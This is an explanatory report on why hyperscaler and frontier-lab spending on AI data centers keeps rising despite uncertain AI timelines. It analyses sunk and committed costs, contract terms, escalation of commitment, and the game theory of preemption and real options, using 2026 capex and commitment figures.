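# Why AI investment keeps growing while the arrival of advanced AI stays uncertain: sunk costs, rivalry and self-reinforcing spending

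## Why AI computing capacity is bought years before its worth is known

Companies need computing capacity, or compute, both to train AI models and to run them for customers. This compute sits in data centers, and spending on data centers is at a record high. Four American companies, Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft and Meta, together expect capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of their spending. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers, chips and power supply.

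What the capacity will be worth depends a good deal on how capable AI becomes and how soon, and informed people disagree about the timing by ten years or more. A company that wanted to know before investing would have to wait while its competitors built, and none of the four companies is waiting. One explanation is that large commitments and rivalry make waiting impossible, and can keep companies spending whether or not the forecasts behind the investment are right.

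### Who rents, who builds and who pays

The most demanding customers for compute are the frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable models. They rent much of it from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The contracts can run for years. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports that Anthropic has promised Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, regardless of how much capacity it uses. Ordinary businesses also rent from the hyperscalers for AI, storage and databases.

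Hyperscalers also use the capacity they build for their own work. Microsoft has its own AI models and an assistant, Copilot, and has struggled to divide its capacity between its partners and itself. Meta uses compute for its core business, new products and training its own models. *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business news service 第一财经, reports that Meta told investors in October 2026 that it had enough compute to stay flexible among these uses. A company can therefore find some use for the machines without believing in one particular future of AI, though some uses may earn much less than others.

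Outside developers build some data centers and lease them to the companies that use them. Meta is combining ownership and leasing in Louisiana and Texas, where it owns a fifth of two projects expected to cost $41 billion. It will put up a fifth of the money and then pay rent, starting in 2029 in Louisiana and 2028 in Texas. Most of the money for the wider build-out still comes from the hyperscalers' established businesses, such as search advertising, online retail and office software, although capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta exceeded cash from operations in the latest quarter.

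### From order to use

A data center consists of land, a supply of electricity, a building with cooling, and the servers that hold the chips. These parts last for very different lengths of time. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went to the data centers themselves, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. Microsoft's split a year earlier was closer to even, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyzes the company for its customers.

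A server becomes outdated even when it isn't running, because newer chips keep coming out. If it waits a year for electricity, it loses roughly a sixth of its six-year useful life. Builders therefore start with land and power and install the chips last.

Getting power is usually the slowest part of building a data center. A developer applies to the local utility for a connection, and the utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load. If they can't, someone has to reinforce them. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (Butt, Fatima and Li, 2026) cites International Energy Agency estimates that developing a data center takes roughly one to three years, while planning, permitting and completing new grid infrastructure takes five to 15. Many sites need no new lines, so their data centers can open on the shorter schedule. But around 20%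 of the capacity that companies worldwide plan to add through 2030 could face connection delays.

Spending more money shortens this wait only modestly, which helps explain why companies with cash to spare still queue for the grid. Butt and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt data center whose developer spends $100 million on solar panels and batteries to draw less from the grid. The required connection shrank by only about 6% with a nearly steady computing load, and by 13.3% with a load that rises and falls over the day. The model leaves out gas turbines, which some builders have installed on site, so it understates how much a developer can reduce its need for the grid.

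Chips take months to make, but buyers must first reserve factory output and memory. Alphabet has signed multiyear agreements for equipment and other inputs. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects higher memory and storage prices to help push up spending in the first half of 2027, according to *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长* (2026), an account of the October earnings call by the Chinese financial site 金融界.

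Any of these steps can be delayed, and a delay lowers reported spending, so one quarter's capex is a poor guide to what a company thinks of AI. Microsoft had forecast capex of more than $50 billion for July to September 2026 but spent $45.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Hood attributed the shortfall partly to late deliveries of capacity from outside developers, and told analysts that demand still exceeded supply.

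Together, these steps mean that a data center ordered in December 2026 would open between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029, if grid power is available in time. The buyer has to choose its size based on the demand expected at that date. When Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced in October 2025 that the company would nearly double its data center footprint in two years, he was betting on demand in the autumn of 2027.

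The longer the lead time, the time between ordering capacity and being able to use it, the more an error in the forecast compounds. Suppose capacity and demand match today, and a company builds for demand growth of *g* a year while the actual rate turns out to be *a*. After *T* years, demand as a multiple of capacity is

$$\left(\frac{1+a}{1+g}\right)^T$$

Suppose a company builds for demand to grow by 40% a year, which is close to the rate Amazon believes its cloud business, AWS, can exceed in both 2027 and 2028. If demand grows by 20% a year instead, 14% of the capacity is idle after one year, 27% after two and 37% after three. If demand grows by 60% a year, customers want about 50% more than the company can supply after three years. A company that could build capacity in three months would hardly need to forecast demand.

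### Capability timelines and revenue timelines

People who ask when advanced AI will arrive may want a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability (a capability timeline) or of when that ability will bring in a stated amount of money (a revenue timeline).

Published forecasts of AI capabilities differ widely and change over time. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best humans, at least most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate of November 27, 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that AI would speed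 up its own development so sharply that it surpassed every human expert before 2029.

Patel and Erdil are forecasting slightly different events, so some of the ten-year gap between their dates may come from differing definitions. The range within Erdil's own forecast makes planning a data center just as difficult. Erdil sees a one-in-five chance of upheaval at about the time the data center would open, and an even chance that full automation will still not have arrived in 2040.

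Servers installed between late 2027 and late 2029 will reach the end of their six-year lives between late 2033 and late 2035. If Patel's dates are right, expert-level AI will exist for at least half of each server's life. If full automation arrives at Erdil's median date, the servers will have been scrapped years earlier and will have had to earn back their cost from AI that falls short of it. Only the building, if it lasts 40 years, is a reasonable bet under both forecasts.

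The delay between an AI capability and the revenue from it varies. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) calls Muse Wonder, released in October 2026, Meta's first frontier model. Meta told investors that the Muse models take a great deal of compute to run, and that it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would allow a profit "once the revenue lines are at scale". At Microsoft, revenue has come early. Its cloud business, Azure, took in $33.2 billion from July to September, 48% more than a year before, while full automation was still in dispute.

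Hyperscalers mostly justify their spending by the revenue they expect it to bring. Amazon believes that AWS can become a trillion-dollar revenue business in the next five to ten years, a range wide enough to fit many different views about AI. Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of superintelligence in the companies' reports to investors, found none for Amazon or Google. Executives have good reasons to talk to shareholders about sales, and some may privately expect far more from AI. But the two largest spenders publicly base their investment on demand for cloud services, so their capital spending may depend more on forecasts of that demand than on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

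### Spending in late 2026

The four largest spenders made just over $210 billion in capital expenditures from July to September 2026, 84% more than in the same months of 2025.

| Company | Capex, July to September 2026 | Expected for all of 2026 | Outlook for 2027, as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion | "meaningfully more" than in 2026 |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | a significant increase |
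| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion | faster growth from January to June |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | no figure, but continued heavy investment |

Amazon's quarterly figure includes finance leases, while its yearly figure counts only cash. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion. 金融界 gives Microsoft's $170 billion for the fiscal year ending in June 2027, while Herrera gives it for calendar 2026. Only Herrera's reading fits the quarterly figures, because two quarters of about $45 billion and $50 billion, followed by faster growth, would bring the fiscal year's total well above $170 billion.

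Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, so its forecast range for the year implies at least $49 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $34.9 billion in the third. A company that forecasts such a jump with two months left in the year has presumably placed most of the orders already.

Outside estimates of spending growth in 2027 range from a bit over a third to 60%. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined trillion dollars that year, barring a serious effort to slow AI down. Melissa Otto of S&P Global, whom Gerut quotes, expects spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. The research firm TrendForce, which adds Oracle and four Chinese companies for a total of nine, estimates $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to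 exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The totals are hard to compare because the three estimates cover different things.

### The claim in four parts

The idea that commitments and rivalry keep investment going, whatever the forecasts, combines four statements. Each could be true without the others.

1. Costs are sunk. Companies have already spent so much, and promised so much more, that stopping now would save them little.
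2. Rivals prevent waiting. A company that holds back until it knows more loses customers, chips, power or technical position to one that doesn't, and may never get them back.
3. Spending feeds itself. One firm's investment gives other firms reasons to invest, or supplies them with the means.
4. Forecasts matter little. Investment would stay roughly where it is even if people came to expect advanced AI, or the revenue from it, much later than they do now.

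The first statement needs the most revision before anyone can test it. On the textbook view, money that can't be recovered is no reason to spend more, so the argument has to rest on something else, such as contracts that still bind or a finished building that makes the next rack of servers cheaper to add. The fourth statement is the boldest, and record capital spending is weak evidence for it because customer demand could also explain the spending. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), and Microsoft cannot fill the orders it has.

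Even the executives' statements fit both explanations, fear of rivals and strong customer demand. Amazon's management conceded to an analyst that it might be more convenient to spread the capital spending over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in". While demand and forecasts are both rising, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The difference would become visible if the forecasts got worse and the companies had to decide whether to keep building.

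## What is already spent, what is promised and what can still be avoided

If a company loses faith in its forecast halfway through a building program, how much it can save by stopping depends on its mix of three kinds of cost. A sunk cost is money it has already spent and cannot recover. A committed cost is money it has not yet spent but must pay under contract, wholly or in part, even if it stops. An avoidable cost is future spending it can still cancel without penalty.

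A data center has all three, in proportions that shift as the work goes on. At a site with a finished building and chips on order, they divide roughly like this:

| Item | Kind of cost at that point |
|---|---|
| Construction, permits, grid studies and upgrades | Sunk |
| Land | Sunk only as far as the resale price falls short of the purchase price |
| Chips and memory on order | Committed, up to the charge for canceling |
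| Electricity under a take-or-pay contract (a minimum bill, whatever the use) | Committed |
| Electricity beyond that minimum, staff, repairs | Avoidable |
| The next building and the next generation of chips | Avoidable |

The same machine can be a sunk cost for one company and a committed cost for another. When Anthropic rents servers from Google for several years, Google has already paid for the servers, while Anthropic has committed to paying the rent.

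### The sunk-cost rule

Economics textbooks teach that sunk costs should not affect the next decision. Suppose a firm has already spent *S* on a project. It owes a further *C* under contract and would have to pay a fraction *f* of that even if it canceled. It can still avoid spending *A*, and it expects the finished project to bring in *R*. From this point on, finishing yields *R* − *A* − *C*, and stopping yields −*fC*. The firm should finish if

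$$R > A + (1-f)\,C$$

*S* does not appear because the firm has lost it either way. If *f* is 1, the committed cost drops out too, so the firm should treat it like a sunk cost.

Suppose a company is building a $10 billion data center. It has spent $2 billion, ordered $3 billion of chips with a 40% cancellation charge, and not yet committed the other $5 billion. Before breaking ground, it needed to expect at least $10 billion in revenue. To justify finishing, it now needs only $6.8 billion, which is the $8 billion still to be paid minus the $1.2 billion cancellation charge it would owe if it stopped. If its forecast drops from $12 billion to $7 billion, it should still finish, because it would lose $3 billion overall by finishing and $3.2 billion by stopping.

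If the forecast falls but stays between $6.8 billion and $10 billion, the company should still finish the data center, and doing so is not the sunk cost fallacy. But it should refuse to build a second, identical data center with the same $7 billion forecast, because that one would require the full $10 billion. Sunk costs can therefore explain why companies finish projects but not why they keep starting new ones, as they have done on a much larger scale in 2026. Any argument that past spending drives new projects needs another mechanism.

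### Good reasons to build on past spending

A finished site is cheap to run. Suppose an AI chip costs $30,000 to buy and install, lasts six years and draws 1.4 kilowatts including its cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it uses about $980 of electricity a year. Leaving aside staff and the building, the chip must earn about $6,000 a year to cover its purchase and electricity. Once it is installed, though, its owner will run it for anything above $980, so rental prices could fall by four-fifths without anyone switching it off. Low running costs keep existing capacity in use, but they don't lead anyone to buy more. If anything, they discourage buying, because old chips that stay on the market hold down what new ones can earn.

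The building and its power connection make further purchases more attractive. If a $10 billion data center follows Alphabet's recent split, $6.5 billion goes on equipment and $3.5 billion on the rest. When the equipment is due for replacement, the next set has to earn back only $6.5 billion, 35% less than the original project, and the owner does not have to wait again for a grid connection.

However, the owner could also sell or lease the site. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic's borrowing, points out that a site with a large power connection, permits and equipment isn't interchangeable with an empty parcel of land. The shortage of power makes such sites valuable, and therefore easier to leave. If other companies would pay well for the site, the owner gives up that money by staying, so much of the $3.5 billion isn't sunk.

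According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the company's share prospectus, Anthropic secures some data center space early and waits to order the chips until its needs "are more certain". This commits the company to the space, which has a long lead time, while it can still avoid spending on the chips, which cost more.

Capacity might also pay for itself by deterring a competitor. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that an established firm can hold spare capacity as a threat to flood the market if a rival enters. In the model Dixit (1980) presented in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, the rival believes this threat only if the established firm would use the capacity after the rival entered. The firm is more likely to use capacity it has already paid for, because only the running cost remains.

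Suppose the market price is 100 minus the total number of units sold. A unit of capacity costs 30 to build and 10 to run, and a rival must also pay 200 to enter. If the two firms choose their capacity at the same time, each sells 20 units at a price of 60. The rival makes 400 before paying the 200, so entering is profitable. If the established firm instead builds 32 units first, it would use them all even against a competitor, because running them costs only 10 each. The rival's best response would be to sell 14 units at a price of 54, which earns 196, less than the cost of entry, so it stays out. The established firm then sells its 32 units at 68 and makes 896, almost the 900 it would make if nobody could enter. The investment deters the rival because it is irreversible. If the established firm could return the capacity for a refund, it would cut back to 20 units once the rival arrived,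 and the rival, knowing this, would enter.

This theory fits the largest AI companies badly. Amazon can't keep Microsoft out of a market Microsoft is already in, and spare capacity is a strange explanation for spending when Microsoft can't fill its orders. Spare capacity may do more to discourage smaller cloud companies. Evidence from other industries is also thin. Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, looked at 38 chemical products and found that established producers rarely built spare capacity to keep others out. The deterrent also lasts only as long as the equipment. Eaton and Lipsey (1980), in *Exit Barriers are Entry Barriers*, showed that a firm relying on it has to replace its capital before the old capital wears out, or a rival can wait until then to enter. Servers last six years, so an AI company would have to keep repeating the expense.

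### Escalation of commitment

Managers don't always follow the textbook, and the best-known evidence is Staw's (1976) *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. Staw asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with two divisions. Half of them chose which division would get $10 million of research money, while the other half read that a previous executive had made the choice. All the students then saw whether the chosen division had done well or badly over the following years, and divided another $20 million between the two.

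Students who had personally picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money. The averages in the other three groups ranged from about $8 million to $9.5 million. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, in which people put in more money to prove they were right the first time.

Later work supports the sunk-cost effect but does not settle its size. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and colleagues, 2012) pooled decades of studies and found that both sunk costs and personal responsibility make people more likely to persist. *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (Friedman, Pommerenke, Lukose and colleagues, 2007) had people play a treasure-hunting game with real payoffs and found only small, erratic effects. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed California banks for nine years and found that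 they wrote off bad loans more quickly after their senior managers had changed, as one would expect if the people who made the loans were reluctant to admit the mistake.

Escalation is a poor explanation of the AI boom so far. The students in Staw's experiment escalated after bad news about the division they had picked, but gave no unusual amount to a successful one. Many executives at AI companies are personally identified with the spending, but the news in 2026 has mostly been good, with cloud revenue growing very fast. Escalation would matter more in a downturn, when it could delay cuts that are justified under the sunk-cost rule.

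### How binding the contracts are

Contracts give companies a stronger reason to keep paying than pride does. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet told investors it had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, plus $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that have not yet begun. The purchase commitments alone equal more than four and a half years of Alphabet's capital spending at the 2026 rate.

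Not all of these commitments are for data centers. In its second-quarter filing, Alphabet (2026) reported a total of $811.0 billion at the end of June, mainly long-term supply agreements and open purchase orders for technical infrastructure and inventory. The total also includes content licenses and take-or-pay energy contracts, and some of the inventory is for computing systems that Alphabet sells to others. About a quarter of the total was short-term. Where an agreement has variable terms, Alphabet counts only the minimum, so its actual spending could be higher. It could also try to delay or shrink some orders, but it depends on the same suppliers for its next generation of machines and would have reason to treat them well.

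Alphabet's spending commitments rose by $113 billion between June and September. Earlier commitments can oblige the company to pay, but it chose to add the new ones, which suggests that past decisions aren't forcing it to keep investing.

Anthropic's total is harder to establish, because several figures appeared within three weeks. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the company left the sum blank in the prospectus it filed on October 26, before its first public sale of shares. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, added up at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated roughly $800 billion. On November 2 Anthropic reported a total of $895.4 billion, which covers all purchase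 commitments and leases, including those it signed after September. By November 10 the figure was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Most of the difference between $475 billion and $900.9 billion probably comes from people counting different things. New purchases account for some of it, since the minimum Anthropic owes Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the October and November filings.

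Anthropic owes only part of the $895.4 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds up minimum payments of $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors quotes Anthropic's statement that about $213.8 billion of the total can be terminated or depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing. The other $681.6 billion has no such terms. The amount owed regardless of use is therefore between $276 billion and $682 billion, and the termination rights and conditions differ a good deal between suppliers.

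| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | How it could end early |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion by mid-2033 | Microsoft's breach, or block by block if Microsoft fails to deliver |
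| SpaceX | about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | 90 days' notice from either side, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion of a larger deal | Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility |

Most of the payments that Anthropic may still be able to avoid are due in the later years. Of the $69.8 billion that it expected to pay in the 12 months after September 2026, only $4.3 billion (6%) was conditional or terminable. The share is about 25% for everything due after that. About half of the $900.9 billion falls due between 2031 and 2045. If its forecast changed, Anthropic could do little about its payments in 2027 but could change those of the 2030s considerably.

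A lab pays more to keep its compute costs avoidable, which pushes it to commit. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and says this costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multiyear contracts. SpaceX's agreements have also become less flexible. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms on file in June and October and finds that the earliest date for giving notice moved from about August 2026 to January 2027, while the monthly bill more than doubled.

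OpenAI's best-known figure, commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, was much looser. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that figure on social media in November 2025. The deals OpenAI had announced by then ranged from cloud contracts, such as $250 billion with Microsoft, to a letter of intent with the chipmaker Nvidia for 10 gigawatts of capacity. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030.

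The two totals cover different periods, which could explain why the lower is less than half the higher. If spending grew by 25% a year, the first five of the eight years would take about $580 billion of the $1.4 trillion. The lower figure may therefore be the same plan over a shorter period, or it may be a real retreat, and we can't tell which from the totals alone. OpenAI did go on to take 20-year leases at a campus of about 4.25 gigawatts under construction in Ohio, according to *NVIDIA, the Circle Draws In* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The 20 years run from the completion of each building.

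Some announced figures are firm. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over a decade, and the prospectus now shows a binding minimum of $110.0 billion. Adding up the companies' totals doesn't show what the industry owes, however. Anthropic's promises to Google help pay for equipment that Google has promised to buy, so the same servers may be counted twice.

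### Who loses if a customer stops paying

A contract can bind a company only as far as the company can pay. Anthropic sells mostly by usage, and many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little notice, as Kahn points out. If enough of them did, Anthropic would have to renegotiate, and the companies behind it would bear the loss.

Epoch AI traces who would bear the losses on $34.5 billion of debt that pays for Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which backs most of the debt, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go first to the holders of $30 billion in senior debt, and Broadcom covers what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The holders of the remaining $4.5 billion, the junior debt, are repaid last. If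 the lenders have paid out the full amount and the racks sell for 40% of it, or $13.8 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.2 billion and the junior lenders would lose everything.

Broadcom has a further stake in Anthropic's solvency. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom's notes fund Anthropic's chip rent, an example of circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customer. Google guarantees the rent on data centers that another company, Fluidstack, leases on Anthropic's behalf. At the Ohio campus, Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion, but it would pay only if OpenAI defaulted and a new tenant or a sale failed to cover the guaranteed value.

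These guarantors would have reason to accept lower or later payments before forcing a default, because they also profit from selling chips and cloud services to the same customers. So the contracts are likely to be firmest while business is good, when the labs would want the capacity anyway. In a bad downturn, some of the money "owed regardless" would be negotiable. Even if companies stopped adding capacity, most existing machines would stay on, under new owners or at lower rents, because they would be cheap enough to run.

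### Equipment that has to be replaced

Chips usually become outdated before they wear out. A newer chip does more work with the same electricity, so at a site with no power to spare, every old chip uses electricity that a newer one could do more with. Accountants spread the purchase price over the chip's expected useful life, which is called depreciation, and companies disagree about how long that life is. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

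Alphabet's capital expenditure was $80.6 billion in the first half of 2026 and its depreciation was $13.6 billion, so most of the cost of its recent purchases has not yet been deducted from its profits. That cost will be deducted quickly, with an investment falling to 62% of its original book value after three years and about a quarter after six. These figures use Alphabet's split between equipment and buildings and assume that the buildings depreciate over 20 years.

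The short life of AI equipment weakens the idea that companies are locked in by what they have spent. A railroad can use its tracks for decades, but an AI company has to replace most of its assets every six years, and it can avoid the cost of each replacement until it signs the order. If it stops believing in the forecast, it can keep the buildings and let the equipment age without replacing it.

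It could also do so for a while before customers noticed, because capital spending has grown so fast that most of the equipment is new. Suppose a company doubles its server purchases every year for six years and then stops. A year later, 98% of its servers, measured by cost, would still be within their six-year lives. That share would fall to 89% after three years and 51% after five, and the remaining servers would reach the end of their lives in the sixth year.

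A company that paused could thus keep serving its current customers with the machines it has. It would give up growth and the efficiency of newer chips, and if its competitors kept doubling their orders every year, after three years they would have eight times as much new equipment on order as when it paused. Most of the pressure to keep buying comes from the prospect of falling behind and from customers still waiting for capacity, and much less comes from the money already spent.

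## The value of waiting, and how a rival reduces it

One can judge how much of the hurry comes from competitors by imagining an AI industry without any. In *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* (2024), David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, asked readers to suppose that AI was certain to matter as much as the internet, and that they controlled the only AI company in the world. On how fast they would build data centers, Cahn wrote, "You would take your time." Rather than commit to several years of construction at once, the company would let some revenue come in, see how liquid cooling held up, put power plants where it wanted them, and redesign its buildings as chips and models changed.

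Cahn therefore sees the dispute over AI spending as being about its speed, not its eventual size. Strong believers in AI even have an extra reason to go slowly, because fast progress makes today's data centers outdated sooner. In this account, Amazon, Microsoft and Google hurry anyway because each would lose to the others any land, power and customers it left.

Comparing a sole AI company with today's industry exaggerates the effect of the race, though, because the sole company would be smaller as well as slower. A company without competitors builds less because extra capacity lowers the price of everything it sells. In the market used earlier to explain deterrence, one firm would build 30 units and two firms would build 40 between them, even without any hurry or uncertainty.

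### Why a sole firm would wait

The theory behind Cahn's answer treats an investment opportunity like a financial option, which is a right to buy something later without an obligation to do so. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) gives the standard account. A firm that builds today gives up the chance to wait until next year, when it will know more. The firm should count the value of that lost chance as a cost of building now, along with the land and the chips.

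Waiting is valuable only if the firm cannot recover the full cost of a project, does not know what it will earn, and can postpone it. The missing information must also arrive in time to change the decision. A firm that expects to learn nothing new in the next year gains nothing by waiting, unless costs fall or demand grows.

The value of waiting can be large. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until a project is worth twice what it costs. In the simplest version of their problem, the cost *K* is fixed, while the project's value *V* grows at an average rate *μ* but moves up and down with volatility *σ* (the standard deviation of its yearly change). With an interest rate *r*, the firm should build once

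$$V \ge \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}K, \qquad \beta=\tfrac12-\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}+\sqrt{\left(\tfrac12-\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\right)^2+\frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

With interest at 5%, average growth of 2% and volatility of 10%, a project has to be worth exactly twice its cost before a company should invest, which matches McDonald and Siegel's factor of two. The threshold rises to 3.2 times the cost at 25% volatility and 4.3 times at 35%. Pindyck found that a firm that can't undo its investment should also choose much less capacity than one that can. By these standards, a company with no rivals, facing the disagreements over AI, would wait longer to invest and build less capacity.

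### The same decision with a rival

A small example shows how a competitor changes the value of waiting. A data center costs 100 to build. Demand for AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, and it will be clear which in a year. To a firm with no rival, the data center is worth 260 if demand is strong and 40 if it is weak. The firm discounts future money by 10% a year.

If it builds now, its expected profit is half of 260 plus half of 40, minus the cost of 100, which comes to 50. If it waits, it builds only when demand turns out to be strong, and earns

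$$\frac{\tfrac12(260-100)}{1.1}=72.7$$

Building now is profitable, but waiting is better by 22.7. If the firm waits, it builds a year later in the good case but avoids spending 100 on something worth 40 in the bad case.

Now add a rival with the same costs and the same information. If demand is strong, a firm that builds a year before the other gets 240 and the one that follows gets 105. If both build at the same time, whether now or in a year, each gets 170. Weak demand still leaves any firm that has built with 40. The firm's expected profit then depends on what the rival does:

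| | The rival builds now | The rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| The firm builds now | 5 | 40 |
| The firm waits | 2.3 | 31.8 |

The firm earns more by building now whether or not its rival does, though only slightly more if the rival builds. The rival faces the same choice, so both build now and each expects 5, when each could have expected 31.8 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had held back. It arises even though neither firm has misjudged the odds or believed its own publicity.

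The result depends on fairly small differences in payoffs. If an early lone builder gets 220 instead of 240, its expected profit falls from 40 to 30, slightly less than the 31.8 from waiting together. Each firm now prefers to wait if it is confident the other will wait, but still prefers to build if the other builds. Economists call this an assurance game. A firm should wait only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that its rival will.

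Companies could be wrong about which of these games they are playing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast in AI isn't clearly good even for a selfish company, however firmly everyone involved describes it as a race. In the version with 220, two firms convinced they were in a prisoner's dilemma would both build, and each would take the other's construction as proof that it was right.

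In the example, a rival greatly reduces the confidence in strong demand that a firm needs before building, but forecasts still matter. A sole firm would build at once only if the chance of strong demand were above 80%. In the prisoner's dilemma with 240, both firms build at any chance above 48%. But if the chance fell from 50% to below 44%, each firm would do better to wait, whatever the other did.

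### From one year to any date

Real companies can choose any date, so they have more room to get ahead of each other. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) studied two firms deciding when to adopt an innovation. If the best date for a lone adopter were 2030 and the first to adopt earned more than the second, each firm would want to go slightly before the other, in 2029, then in 2028, and so on. This is preemption, investing early so that a rival does not take the position first. It stops at the date when going first is so premature that it earns no more than going second, because adopting too early has cancelled the whole advantage of being first. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that both firms can adopt late if going first gains them little, and that payoffs need not be equal when more than two firms compete.

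Grenadier's *Option Exercise Games* (2002) finds that competition "drastically erodes" the value of the option to wait, so firms invest when the expected profit is very close to zero. A sole firm following the formula above waits until the project is worth several times its cost, which leaves it a wide margin for error. Competing firms have so little margin that a moderate downgrade of their forecast can turn the next project into a loss.

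Some rivals do wait. Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, modeled two firms that can each start research toward a patent only one of them can win, and whose value rises and falls over time. Once one firm starts, it might make the breakthrough any day, so the other loses its reason to wait and starts soon afterward. The first firm gets only a short lead. If both firms foresee this, they may both wait, even longer than a sole firm would.

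A companion paper, *Real Options and Game Theory* (Weeds, 2002), gives a numerical example of the two outcomes. The research costs 100 and its expected return just covers that cost, so the opportunity's entire value comes from being able to wait.

| Assumptions | Value to a single owner | Combined value to two rivals | What the rivals do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly breakthrough rate, 25% volatility | 40 | 12 | One preempts the other |
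| Breakthrough rate of 20% | 40 | 5 | One preempts the other |
| Breakthrough rate of 50% | 40 | 1 | One preempts the other |
| 10% breakthrough rate, 35% volatility | 51 | 47 | Both delay |

A faster breakthrough makes a head start more valuable, and rivalry then destroys almost all the value of waiting. Greater uncertainty preserves more of that value. When volatility rises from 25% to 35%, the rival firms keep nearly all the value a single owner would have gained by waiting.

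Uncertainty about AI is very high, so this result counts against the view that rivalry always stops firms from waiting. But Weeds's firms delay before either has started, whereas hyperscalers and frontier labs began investing years ago. In the model, a firm whose rival has started has much less reason to wait. Hyperscalers and labs also invest repeatedly, while Weeds's firms invest once. Repeated investment does not by itself rule out waiting, however. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* finds that two firms that keep adding capacity in a growing market can still end up investing together, at the best date for society, if demand is volatile enough.

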